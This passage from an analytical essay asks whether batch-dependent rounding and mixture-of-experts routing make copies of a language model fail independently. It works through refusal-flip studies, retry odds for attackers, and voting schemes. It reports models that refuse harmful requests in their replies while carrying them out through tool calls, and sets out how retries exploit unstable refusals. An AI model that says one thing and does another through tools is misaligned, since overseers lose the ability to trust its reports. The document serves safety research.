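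One expert swap can lead to others, because the changed output feeds the routers in later layers. In *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation*, Wang (2026) traced twelve later changes in expert selection in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base to a single swap. In another case, undoing one swap removed a small shift in the model's token probabilities, though the top token was the same with or without the swap. Wang caused these swaps by slightly altering the weights, not by changing the batch, so the cases show what can follow from a swap but not how often server load causes one.

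The invented example also exaggerates the typical damage. A swap at the cutoff replaces the lowest-ranked chosen expert, which has the smallest weight, and with eight experts that weight is usually modest. When Oncescu and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with only its top six experts instead of eight, its scores on four reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks stayed within two points of the original. Exchanging the eighth expert for the ninth should therefore seldom make the model noticeably less capable, though it could still reorder two nearly tied tokens.

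### How often the routes differ

The best measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Developers commonly use one program, the inference engine, to generate the answers and another, the training engine, to calculate the updates. Both engines hold the same weights but run different kernels.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in the inference engine SGLang. They then ran the same text through the training engine Megatron and compared which experts each router chose.

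| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Router decisions that differed | about 10% |
| Tokens with a different expert in at least one layer | 94% |
| Routers that differed for an average token | about 6 |

If each of the 48 routers had differed independently 10% of the time, 99.4% of tokens would have had at least one difference. The actual figure was 94%, which suggests that the differences cluster, with some tokens changing route in many layers and others in none. This would fit Wang's observation that one swap can cause others.

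The changed routes also measurably shifted the token probabilities. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the engines, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It was 0.00154 for the expert model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. When they made the training engine reuse the inference engine's routes, the expert model's figure fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for most of its extra divergence.

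These numbers measure route differences between a training engine and an inference engine, not between two copies on ordinary servers. The two engines differ in much more than batch shape, so 10% is probably too high for copies that run on the same software. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single inference engine can also give varying outputs for the same input, because operators often turn off batch-invariant kernels to gain speed. The paper gives no rate for route changes within one engine.

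*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test closer to the situation of copies, though with a single prompt. Each model received the prompt under five conditions: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed ones. Over five repeats of the test, Qwen3-8B gave one distinct answer and Qwen3-14B gave two; neither model has experts. Of the two models with experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two distinct answers and gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8. Only gpt-oss-20b varied more than Qwen3-14B, and it differs from the others in many ways besides its experts. The tests did not record the routes. An earlier round had given two answers for Qwen3-8B, including the change at token 58 mentioned in the previous section, and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The repeats did not reproduce those counts, so they are best treated as illustrations.

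### The GPT-4 conjecture

In 2023, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave varying answers at temperature zero. One conjecture, made well before anyone had measured the effect of expert routing, was that limits on expert capacity were the cause. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts only a certain number of tokens per batch. If too many tokens are routed to the same expert, it does not process the surplus. One person's answer could then change because other people's requests had filled an expert. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so outsiders could not check this.

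Later findings have made the conjecture unnecessary, although they do not refute it for GPT-4. The outputs of models without experts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also vary with the batch, and rounding is enough to explain why. In the recent expert models that Oncescu and colleagues describe, each token's experts depend only on that token's own scores. Hydari and Iqbal add that routing is not inherently random and can pick the same experts every time if the input, weights, batch and software are the same.

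A capacity limit would also be a different kind of cause. *MoE Pretraining* classes a limit applied separately on each machine as a definitional effect, which changes the calculation itself, rather than a numerical effect, which changes only the order of additions. Such a limit can change which experts process a token even when their scores are not nearly tied, because a full expert accepts no more tokens, however high its score.

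Some newer designs deliberately let other people's requests affect which experts a token uses. In Oncescu and colleagues' scheme, each token keeps its few highest-ranked experts and fills its remaining places only with experts that the GPU must load anyway for other tokens in the batch. With 16 requests per batch, this cut the decoding time of Qwen3-30B's expert layers by 39%, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. On a server that used this scheme, two copies with the same prompt would regularly use different experts because they were batched with different requests.

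Even under ordinary routing, the content of other requests can indirectly affect the arithmetic. Each expert processes only the tokens the router sends to it, so its batch size depends on what the other requests contain. Mixture-of-experts models may therefore add numbers in a greater variety of orders than other models do at the same level of traffic.

### Whether copies vary independently

The third step of the hopeful argument requires copies to vary independently, but rounding error alone does not make them independent. A fixed batch shape gives a fixed result, so if two copies process the same prompt in the same shape throughout, rounding error changes the same tokens in both.

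Copies running batches of different sizes may also add numbers in the same order, as apparently happened with Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batches of 16, 32 and 64. Serving software further reduces the number of possible orders. To save time, it records the GPU operations for certain batch sizes in advance and pads smaller batches to fit. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a pass with 31 tokens can run as 32 with one dummy token added, so the arithmetic is the same as for a pass with 32 real tokens.

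Suppose a near-tie comes up early in an answer and the company's servers use three orders of addition. Half the copies run under order A, a third under order B and a sixth under order C, and only order C flips the token. To an outside observer, the flip looks like a random event with a probability of one in six. Two independent copies would both flip one time in 36, but two copies that always share a batch would both flip one time in six, as would all ten copies in a batch of ten.

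Even within a batch, identical prompts may occasionally produce different outputs, because split attention and ring addition across GPUs can give different results in different slots. Prefix caching makes copies more alike, since a copy that reuses another's stored results for a prompt also reuses their rounding errors.

Changing load makes copies' computations differ much more, especially in long answers. If each pass could use any of three orders of addition, a 500-token answer would have 3⁵⁰⁰ possible computation histories, a number with 239 digits. Few of these differences change the text. Chu and colleagues needed one or two corrections per answer, which suggests that an answer has only a handful of places where it could branch, however many histories are possible.

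Batch histories matter because the KV cache preserves their effects. Gond and colleagues point out that passes in different batches can leave slightly different numbers in the cache even when every token so far has matched. The model rereads that cache for each new token, so at token 300, two copies may have the same batch shape and still produce slightly different logits because their earlier passes were different. After enough passes under changing load, the disturbance to the logits at a near-tie probably behaves much like a separate random draw for each copy.

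That last point is an inference from the mechanism. Testing it would require sending one prompt to many copies under live traffic and counting how often their answers flip together. Gond and colleagues compared each request only with its own solo run, which shows that answers diverge from that run but not whether several copies do so at once.

If the inference is right, how independent the copies are depends on when the requests are sent. If a developer sends one question to five copies at once to take a majority vote, all five requests may land in one batch. They would then share every pass from the start, so little would make their answers differ. If an attacker sends one prompt to a hundred copies over a day, each request would go through a different series of batches, and near-ties between tokens could resolve differently from one answer to the next.

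Even then, the copies would share their weights, which determine where the near-ties are. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) ran the same expert model in two implementations with different kernels and compared their answers to school maths questions. Each solved about a third, and on 21% of all the questions one was right and the other wrong. Two independent solvers with those scores would have disagreed on about 44%, which shows how much shared weights can matter. The paper's conclusion that neither implementation's outputs on individual questions predict the other's therefore goes too far for right and wrong answers.

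## What it means for copies to be decorrelated

Those two implementations gave different verdicts on 21% of the questions, but their wording probably differed on many more. The hopeful argument is about harm, so testing it requires a measure of variation that ignores wording.

### Text, label and outcome

Two outputs differ in text if any token differs. They differ in label if a grader would put them in different classes, such as refusal and compliance. They differ in outcome if they have different effects in the world, for example if only one leads to deleted files.

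| Pair of outputs | Text | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in different words | Differs | Same | Same |
| A shell command and a Python program that delete the same files | Differs | Same | Same |
| Two sets of sabotage instructions, one with an error that makes it useless | Differs | Same | Differs |
| Open compliance through a tool call, and a written refusal alongside the same call | Differs | Differs | Same |

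The two deletion programs may have no lines in common, and software that compares text would rate them as very different, yet both delete the files. A small difference in text can also change the outcome, as in Hydari and Iqbal's database query, where a few tokens changed which customers the agent worked with.

Real models show the behavior in the last row of the table. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models simulated tools in settings such as finance and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in their reply while attempting it through tool calls. One model cited data protection rules in its reply but called the tools that query and export clinical data. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same mismatch in open-weight models.

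Refusals in chat are also a poor guide to what a model does with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run. The prompts in the two settings were worded differently, so this isn't variation between copies, but it does mean that a label flip in a chat experiment need not correspond to any change in an agent's actions.

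*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from the consistency of its trajectories, meaning the actions it takes and their order. Two agents can take quite different actions and still both delete the same database.

Anyone counting outcomes also has to choose the yes-or-no question first. Suppose one copy deletes customer database A and another deletes customer database B. They agree if the question is "did it delete customer data?" and disagree if the question is "did it delete database A?" The broad question is usually the right one for joint failure, because copies that fail in different ways at the same moment have still failed together.

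### From the chance of harm to a correlation

Let p(x) be the probability that a copy does harm on input *x*, over the batch histories and other numerical conditions it might run under. If these conditions never affect the outcome, p(x) is 0 or 1. Accidental variation matters only where it puts p(x) strictly between 0 and 1.

Now pick an input at random from those the copies receive, and let *m* be the average of p(x), which is the overall rate of harm. Send the input to two copies whose numerical conditions vary independently. Both do harm with probability p(x)², which averages E[p²] over all inputs. If one copy's outcome said nothing about the other's, both would do harm with probability m². The difference, E[p²] − m², is the variance of *p*. Dividing it by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, m(1 − m), gives the outcome correlation:

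ρ = Var(p) ÷ [m(1 − m)]

The denominator splits into two parts, since m − m² = (E[p²] − m²) + (m − E[p²]). The first part is Var(p) and the second is E[p(1 − p)], so the same quantity can also be written as

ρ = 1 − E[p(1 − p)] ÷ [m(1 − m)]

The second form is easier to use with experiments. Two copies disagree on input *x* with probability 2p(1 − p), and two fully independent copies would disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). So ρ is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement rate to the rate expected under independence. The two implementations disagreed on 21% of questions, compared with 44% expected under independence, so ρ for right and wrong answers is about 0.52.

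If every p(x) is 0 or 1, ρ is 1. It is 0 only if p(x) is the same for every input. The derivation assumes that the two copies behave independently on any given input, but that is not enough to make ρ 0 when some inputs are more likely to cause failures than others. If one copy fails, the input is more likely to be one of these, so the other copy is more likely to fail too.

Copies in the same batch do not even meet that assumption, so their true correlation is higher than the formula gives.

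### A worked case

Suppose a model receives 10,000 different inputs. It always does harm on 90 of them, does harm half the time on 10, and never does harm on the other 9,900.

- The rate of harm is m = (90 + 5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0095, so m(1 − m) is 0.00941.
- Only the 10 borderline inputs contribute to E[p(1 − p)], which is 10 × 0.25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00025.
- The correlation is ρ = 1 − 0.00025 ÷ 0.00941, or about 0.97.

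A tenth of the inputs that can cause harm are as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the copies are still almost perfectly correlated.

A correlation is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of copies. On a random input, the share of *n* copies that do harm has variance m(1 − m)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n. For independent copies the bracket would be 1. The *n* correlated copies therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

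effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Medical researchers make the same correction when they recruit many patients from each clinic. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* calls the bracketed term the "design effect". In the worked case, 1,000 copies count as about 1.03 independent copies.

| ρ | Effective number of 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
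| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 |

However many copies there are, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

ρ depends heavily on which inputs are tested. If a researcher tested the same model on only the 100 inputs that can cause harm, *m* would be 0.95 and ρ would be 0.47. On only the 10 borderline inputs, ρ would be 0, even though the copies are the same. An experiment that selects prompts near the edge of refusal will make copies look much more independent than they are in ordinary use.

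Other measures of consistency can mislead in the opposite direction. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4E[p(1 − p)]. This works well for their purpose of telling whether an agent will repeat its result. But if every input had a 1% chance of causing harm, copies would be independent, with ρ = 0, and would still score 0.96, because most of the time none of them would cause harm.

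*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ρ under its statistical name, intraclass correlation, with values from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Those agents sampled at random and searched the live web, so rounding error caused at most a small part of their variation.

### Coincident failures in software

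The reasoning behind ρ comes from N-version programming, a much older technique in which several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can together make a very reliable system.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered all the programmers who might have written a piece of software, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose version would fail on input *x*. They proved that versions fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that comes up, and that the variance of θ measures the departure from independence. For copies of a model, different numerical conditions take the place of different programmers, and p(x) takes the place of θ(x).

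They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks one condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. This gives a ρ of 0.04, even though the coins do not influence each other.

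A correlation that small can matter a great deal when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000, and ρ is about 0.03. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes seventeen versions in this case, compared with five if the versions were independent.

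Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could capture everything that matters. Two sets of copies can have nearly the same *m* and ρ but differ in how often every copy fails at once. Suppose that in the first set, half of all copies do harm on 2% of inputs, and none do on the rest. In the second, every copy does harm on 0.5% of inputs, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing harm on any other input. In both cases *m* is about 1% and ρ is about 0.5. But a thousand copies would essentially never all fail together in the first case, and would do so on one input in 200 in the second. The whole distribution of p(x), where it is available, is therefore more informative than ρ.

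### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

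Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, far above the threshold of 2.33.

Their tables imply a ρ of only about 0.018, so the 27 versions would count as about 18 effective ones. But when one version failed on an input, another version picked at random failed on it about 1.8% of the time, roughly 26 times its usual rate. The effective number describes how much the share of failures varies overall, and it understates how often rare failures coincide.

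For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but the first version failed whenever the second did.

The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the process casual. They argued that their own, stricter experiments had turned up very few identical faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. It added that the critics had published no test of whether failures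 coincided. It also cited a NASA study that one of the critics had worked on. That study's 20 programs were written by a method close to the critics' own, and it too rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. The objection about size is more convincing, since the programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

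Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, programs among the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

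Voting still reduced average failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which better programs could outvote. Voting did not remove the shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Those programs came from different models, and copies of one model do worse, according to Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes. Votes among three solutions from the same model achieved 27% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and votes among five achieved 24%. The models sampled at temperature 0.6, so their solutions varied through deliberate random draws,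 a much larger source of variation than rounding. Shared failures were more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

### When decorrelation helps and when it hurts

Independence does make it less likely that many copies do harm at once, which was the last step of the hopeful argument, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of harmful acts. If each of *n* copies has probability *m* of doing harm, the expected number is *n* × *m*, whatever the correlation. For example, if 1,000 copies receive the same input and each has a 1% chance of doing harm, the expected number is 10.

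| | Always matching | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that do harm | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one does | 1% | 99.996% |
| Chance that at least 30 do | 1% | about 1 in 5 million |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | 1% | effectively zero |

When copies are decorrelated, a few fail at a time on a regular basis, instead of many failing together on rare occasions. Which is worse depends on how damage grows with the number of copies that fail at once.

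Independence between copies protects against harms that occur only when many copies act together. A thousand trading agents that all sell at the same moment could crash a market that ten would barely move. Similarly, many copies could flood an emergency line with calls or shut down a large part of a power grid.

Other harms need only one copy to fail. If a single copy publishes a stolen password or gives an attacker a working recipe for a poison, it makes little difference that 999 others refused. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 fails is 1% when the copies always match, but nearly 100% when they are independent. Independence also helps an attacker who can retry. With a 1% failure rate, 100 attempts against independent copies have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas copies that always match would give the same result every time.

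Cross-checking, by contrast, works better when copies fail independently. If five copies are each wrong 1% of the time, a majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes when their errors are independent, but still 1% of the time when the copies always match. Some systems only need to detect disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area that were controlled by two programs and turned red whenever the programs differed. Two copies that always matched would never trigger such a safeguard, even when both were wrong.

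In the worked case with ρ = 0.97, a majority vote of five copies does not reduce the rate of harm. The majority does harm on all 90 of the bad inputs and on half of the 10 borderline ones, just as one copy does. Requiring all five to agree before acting lowers the rate only from 0.95% to 0.90%. An attacker who can retry raises it by about the same amount, from 0.95% to almost 1%, because a few attempts will get through on nearly all the borderline inputs.

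Voting can also make errors more likely. On an input where each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five independent copies is wrong 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more copies are added. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which a system is most reliable with seven versions and becomes less reliable with more.

Whether independent or matching copies give better early warning of a dangerous input depends on when the copies receive it. If all 1,000 copies receive it at once, independent copies give the operator a chance to react, because about ten fail while the rest carry on normally, whereas matching copies all fail together. If the copies receive it one after another, matching copies give the better warning, because the first one fails and the operator can block the input for the others. With independent copies that each have a 1% chance of failing,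 the first failure comes on average at the 100th copy.

The same trade-off affects testing before release. If copies always match, one run of a prompt shows how every copy will respond. If they vary independently, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate on that prompt is below 1%.

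## Whether the variation changes refusals of harmful requests

Calculating ρ requires data on how often two copies disagree about doing harm. The most direct data come from refusal tests, in which a researcher sends a model the same harmful request several times and classifies each answer. The second step of the hopeful argument depends on label flips, where the classification changes between repeats, because they show that the variation has changed whether the model helps.

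### Five greedy runs of 876 requests

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the extra text that attackers sometimes add to get past a model's training. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

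A seed affects only the random draws, so the five runs at temperature zero should have been identical. The table gives the share of requests whose label varied across the five runs.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

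Between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label at temperature zero, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature one. Accidental variation therefore seems to affect whether a model refuses, though less often than deliberate random sampling.

The variation changes wording far more often than it changes labels. Larsen compared the greedy responses of two models byte by byte. All five responses were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Length may explain part of this difference, because a one-sentence refusal has few steps at which a token can flip. Although Qwen 2.5's text varied on about three times as many requests as Llama's, its labels flipped on fewer than twice as many. Among the requests where the text varied, the label flipped for about 19% with Llama and 10% with Qwen 2.5.

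Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found much the same when they repeated greedy runs on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12% to 58% of responses matched byte for byte, while 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, so each model refused nearly the same number of requests in each run, though not exactly the same ones.

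### Noise in the judge

Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Larsen tested for this using the requests to which a model had given five identical greedy responses, since only the judge could cause a flip there. There was one such flip among 643 Llama requests and nine among 154 Qwen 2.5 requests.

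Those nine make up a ninth of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, but the judge probably caused a much larger share. If it was equally unreliable on the other 722 requests, it would have produced about 42 more flips, and more than half of the 81 would be noise. Larsen could not run this check on Gemma 3 or Qwen 3, so the judge may also have caused many of the flips behind Qwen 3's 12.0% rate, the highest at temperature zero.

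Setting the judge's temperature to zero would help, but its verdicts could still vary because it is also a language model running on a shared server. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare pairs of answers at temperature zero, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least consistent judge changed up to 9.7%. The variation can be larger at temperature one, where *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves about 86% of the time. In both studies, the judges chose the better of two answers. Close calls are common in such comparisons, so judgments of refusal may vary less.

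### Estimating the correlation

Larsen does not calculate ρ, but the paper's averages allow a rough estimate. The estimate below is for Llama 3.1 8B, where judge noise was low.

1. Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of runs that received the most common label. With five runs, a 4–1 split scores 0.8 and a 3–2 split scores 0.6. At temperature zero Llama's average was 0.985, and 5.1% of requests had a split of some kind.
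2. Let *a* be the share of requests that split 4–1 and *b* the share that split 3–2. Then a + b = 0.051 and 0.2a + 0.4b = 0.015, which gives a = 0.027 and b = 0.024.
3. Five runs form ten pairs. Four of the ten disagree in a 4–1 split, and six in a 3–2 split. Two greedy runs therefore disagree on 0.4 × 0.027 + 0.6 × 0.024 = 0.025 of requests, or 2.5%.
4. Llama refused 79.3% of the time across all temperatures. Fully independent copies with that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.793 × 0.207 = 0.328 of requests, or 32.8%.
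5. The correlation is ρ = 1 − 0.025 ÷ 0.328, or about 0.92.

At temperature one, the same steps give a disagreement rate of 12% and a ρ of about 0.63.

With ρ at 0.92, if one greedy copy fails to refuse a request, a second copy given the same request also fails about 94% of the time. By the earlier formula, 1,000 such copies count as about 1.1 independent ones. Sampling at temperature one raises that only to 1.6, because most requests get the same result on every draw.

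The estimate of 0.92 uses a refusal rate pooled over all four temperatures, since Larsen does not give one for temperature zero alone. This has little effect, as a rate of 75% would give 0.93 and a rate of 85% would give 0.90. The estimate also reduces the three labels to two by counting every flip as a change between refusing and not refusing. Some flips must have been between partial and full compliance, and others were judge noise. The true disagreement about refusals is therefore lower than 2.5%, so 0.92 is better read as a minimum.

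It is a minimum only for the conditions Larsen tested. All the runs used the same type of GPU, serving software and batch-size setting, and copies in a live service might differ more. ρ also depends on what counts as harm. If only full compliance counts, harm is rarer and independent copies would disagree less often. Claude labelled about 8% of the Llama and Qwen 2.5 responses as full compliance. At that rate, even if all the disagreements involved full compliance, ρ would be about 0.83.

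The other three models give a wider range.

| Model | Two greedy runs disagree | Independent copies would disagree | ρ at temperature 0 | ρ at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.4% | 33.8% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 32.8% | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.6% | 30.4% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.7% | 13.9% | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Qwen 3 has a lower ρ than Llama partly because it refused 92.5% of requests. When failures are that rare, a few disagreements lower ρ a lot, whether they come from the model or from the judge. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts on 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. Subtracting 3.6 percentage points from the disagreement rates of both Qwen models would raise ρ to about 0.97 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.85 for Qwen 3. Nobody has measured the judge's noise on Qwen 3, so it is unclear whether Qwen 3's copies are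 really less correlated than Llama's.

Temperature seems to affect how failures are spread among copies more than how many there are. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 safety prompts, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero and fewer at 0.5 and 0.8. The overall failure rate barely changed with temperature for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, but most of that model's failures at temperature zero were gibberish rather than harmful answers.

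Broadwater also found that fewer prompts had a perfect record over 100 runs than over three. Some of the prompts that lost their perfect record may be borderline, with a small chance of failure in each run. But a judge that mislabeled 0.2% of safe responses as failures would, over 100 runs, record at least one failure for 18% of prompts that always got safe responses. Isolated failures in a long series are therefore weak evidence that a prompt is borderline.

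### Which requests are unstable

Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. These results pool all four temperatures, so they show where a model's responses vary in general, not only under greedy decoding.

| Topic | Requests | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
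| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

The copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Larsen suggests that safety training gives the model clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all. Requests with obvious danger words, such as "bomb", were slightly more stable than others.

This weakens the hope that copies will fail separately, because much of their disagreement concerns requests that few people would call dangerous. Exceptions include a request for harmful instructions that drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones. But ρ isn't necessarily higher for the more serious topics, because it depends on both the disagreement rate and the compliance rate, and models also comply less often on those topics.

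Larsen also estimated how much an attacker would gain by retrying. In 454 cases, about 13% of all combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. The median expected number of attempts in those cases was two, so in half of them the model complied at least every other time. In 69% of them, an attacker would succeed within five attempts. Retrying therefore works mostly on requests that the model often complies with, and rare lapses on requests it usually refuses play a smaller part.

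### Changing the batch on purpose

Larsen's runs left the grouping of requests to the serving software. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) controlled the grouping by sending each prompt under two or more batch conditions with greedy decoding. The paper's four studies pair safety prompts, which cover harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias, with capability questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. If batching affected refusals in particular, the safety labels should change more often than the capability labels.

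In the first study, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, batching seemed to change safety labels more often than capability labels (0.51% against 0.14%). Kadadekar then had a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes, and only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had misclassified a reworded refusal as a different decision. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%.

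That correction may also remove most of the difference between safety and capability. The corrected safety rate is very close to the uncorrected capability rate, and a scorer is less likely to misread a multiple-choice answer than a refusal in free text. However, the correction relies on one reviewer, whose judgments nobody checked.

The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to flip more often than capability labels. Safety flips were 0.94 times as common as capability flips. The safety flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model, and the type of alignment training did not predict it. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's output at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Refusal flips therefore look like a by-product of ordinary text variation.

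The third study kept the batch size at eight and changed which other requests ran alongside the prompt. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected a shift of at least 4.7 percentage points. The flip rates in the first two studies were mostly below 1%, so the third could have missed an effect of a realistic size. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

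If heavy load consistently flipped models from refusing to complying, the variation would add a shared cause of failure by making copies on busy servers less safe at the same time. The studies' counts don't show a consistent direction. In the 15-model study, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In the third study, 28 of 31 flips went towards the unsafe answer, but those flips come from three batch conditions, so the same prompt may appear up to three times and there may be fewer than 31 independent observations.

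In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 flip candidates from the first study on an Nvidia H100, first with standard kernels and then with batch-invariant ones. Under the standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none did under the batch-invariant ones. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips, at least on three small models and one set of software. The other 30 texts did not change even under the standard kernels, although Kadadekar had selected those candidates because they had flipped before. Which requests flip may well depend on the GPU and software, and some of the original flips were probably scoring errors.

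### Why the two papers' rates differ

Larsen's rates at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0%, are 30 to 75 times Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how they counted and in the number formats they used.

Larsen counted a request as flipped if any one of five runs differed, while Kadadekar compared labels between batch conditions. Counting disagreement between two runs instead lowers Llama's figure from 5.1% to 2.5%.

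Three labels also allow more flips than two. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging partial compliance with refusal instead lowered it to 11.4%. Llama's 2.5% would fall to between 1.2% and 1.8% if it shrank in the same proportions.

Kadadekar used FP16, but Larsen's models probably ran in BF16, the less precise format in which their developers released them. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, BF16 produced about seven times as many token flips as FP16. Dividing the estimate for Llama by seven lowers it to roughly 0.2%.

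The close match with 0.16% is partly luck, because each of these factors comes from a different experiment, but it shows that the two sets of results are compatible.

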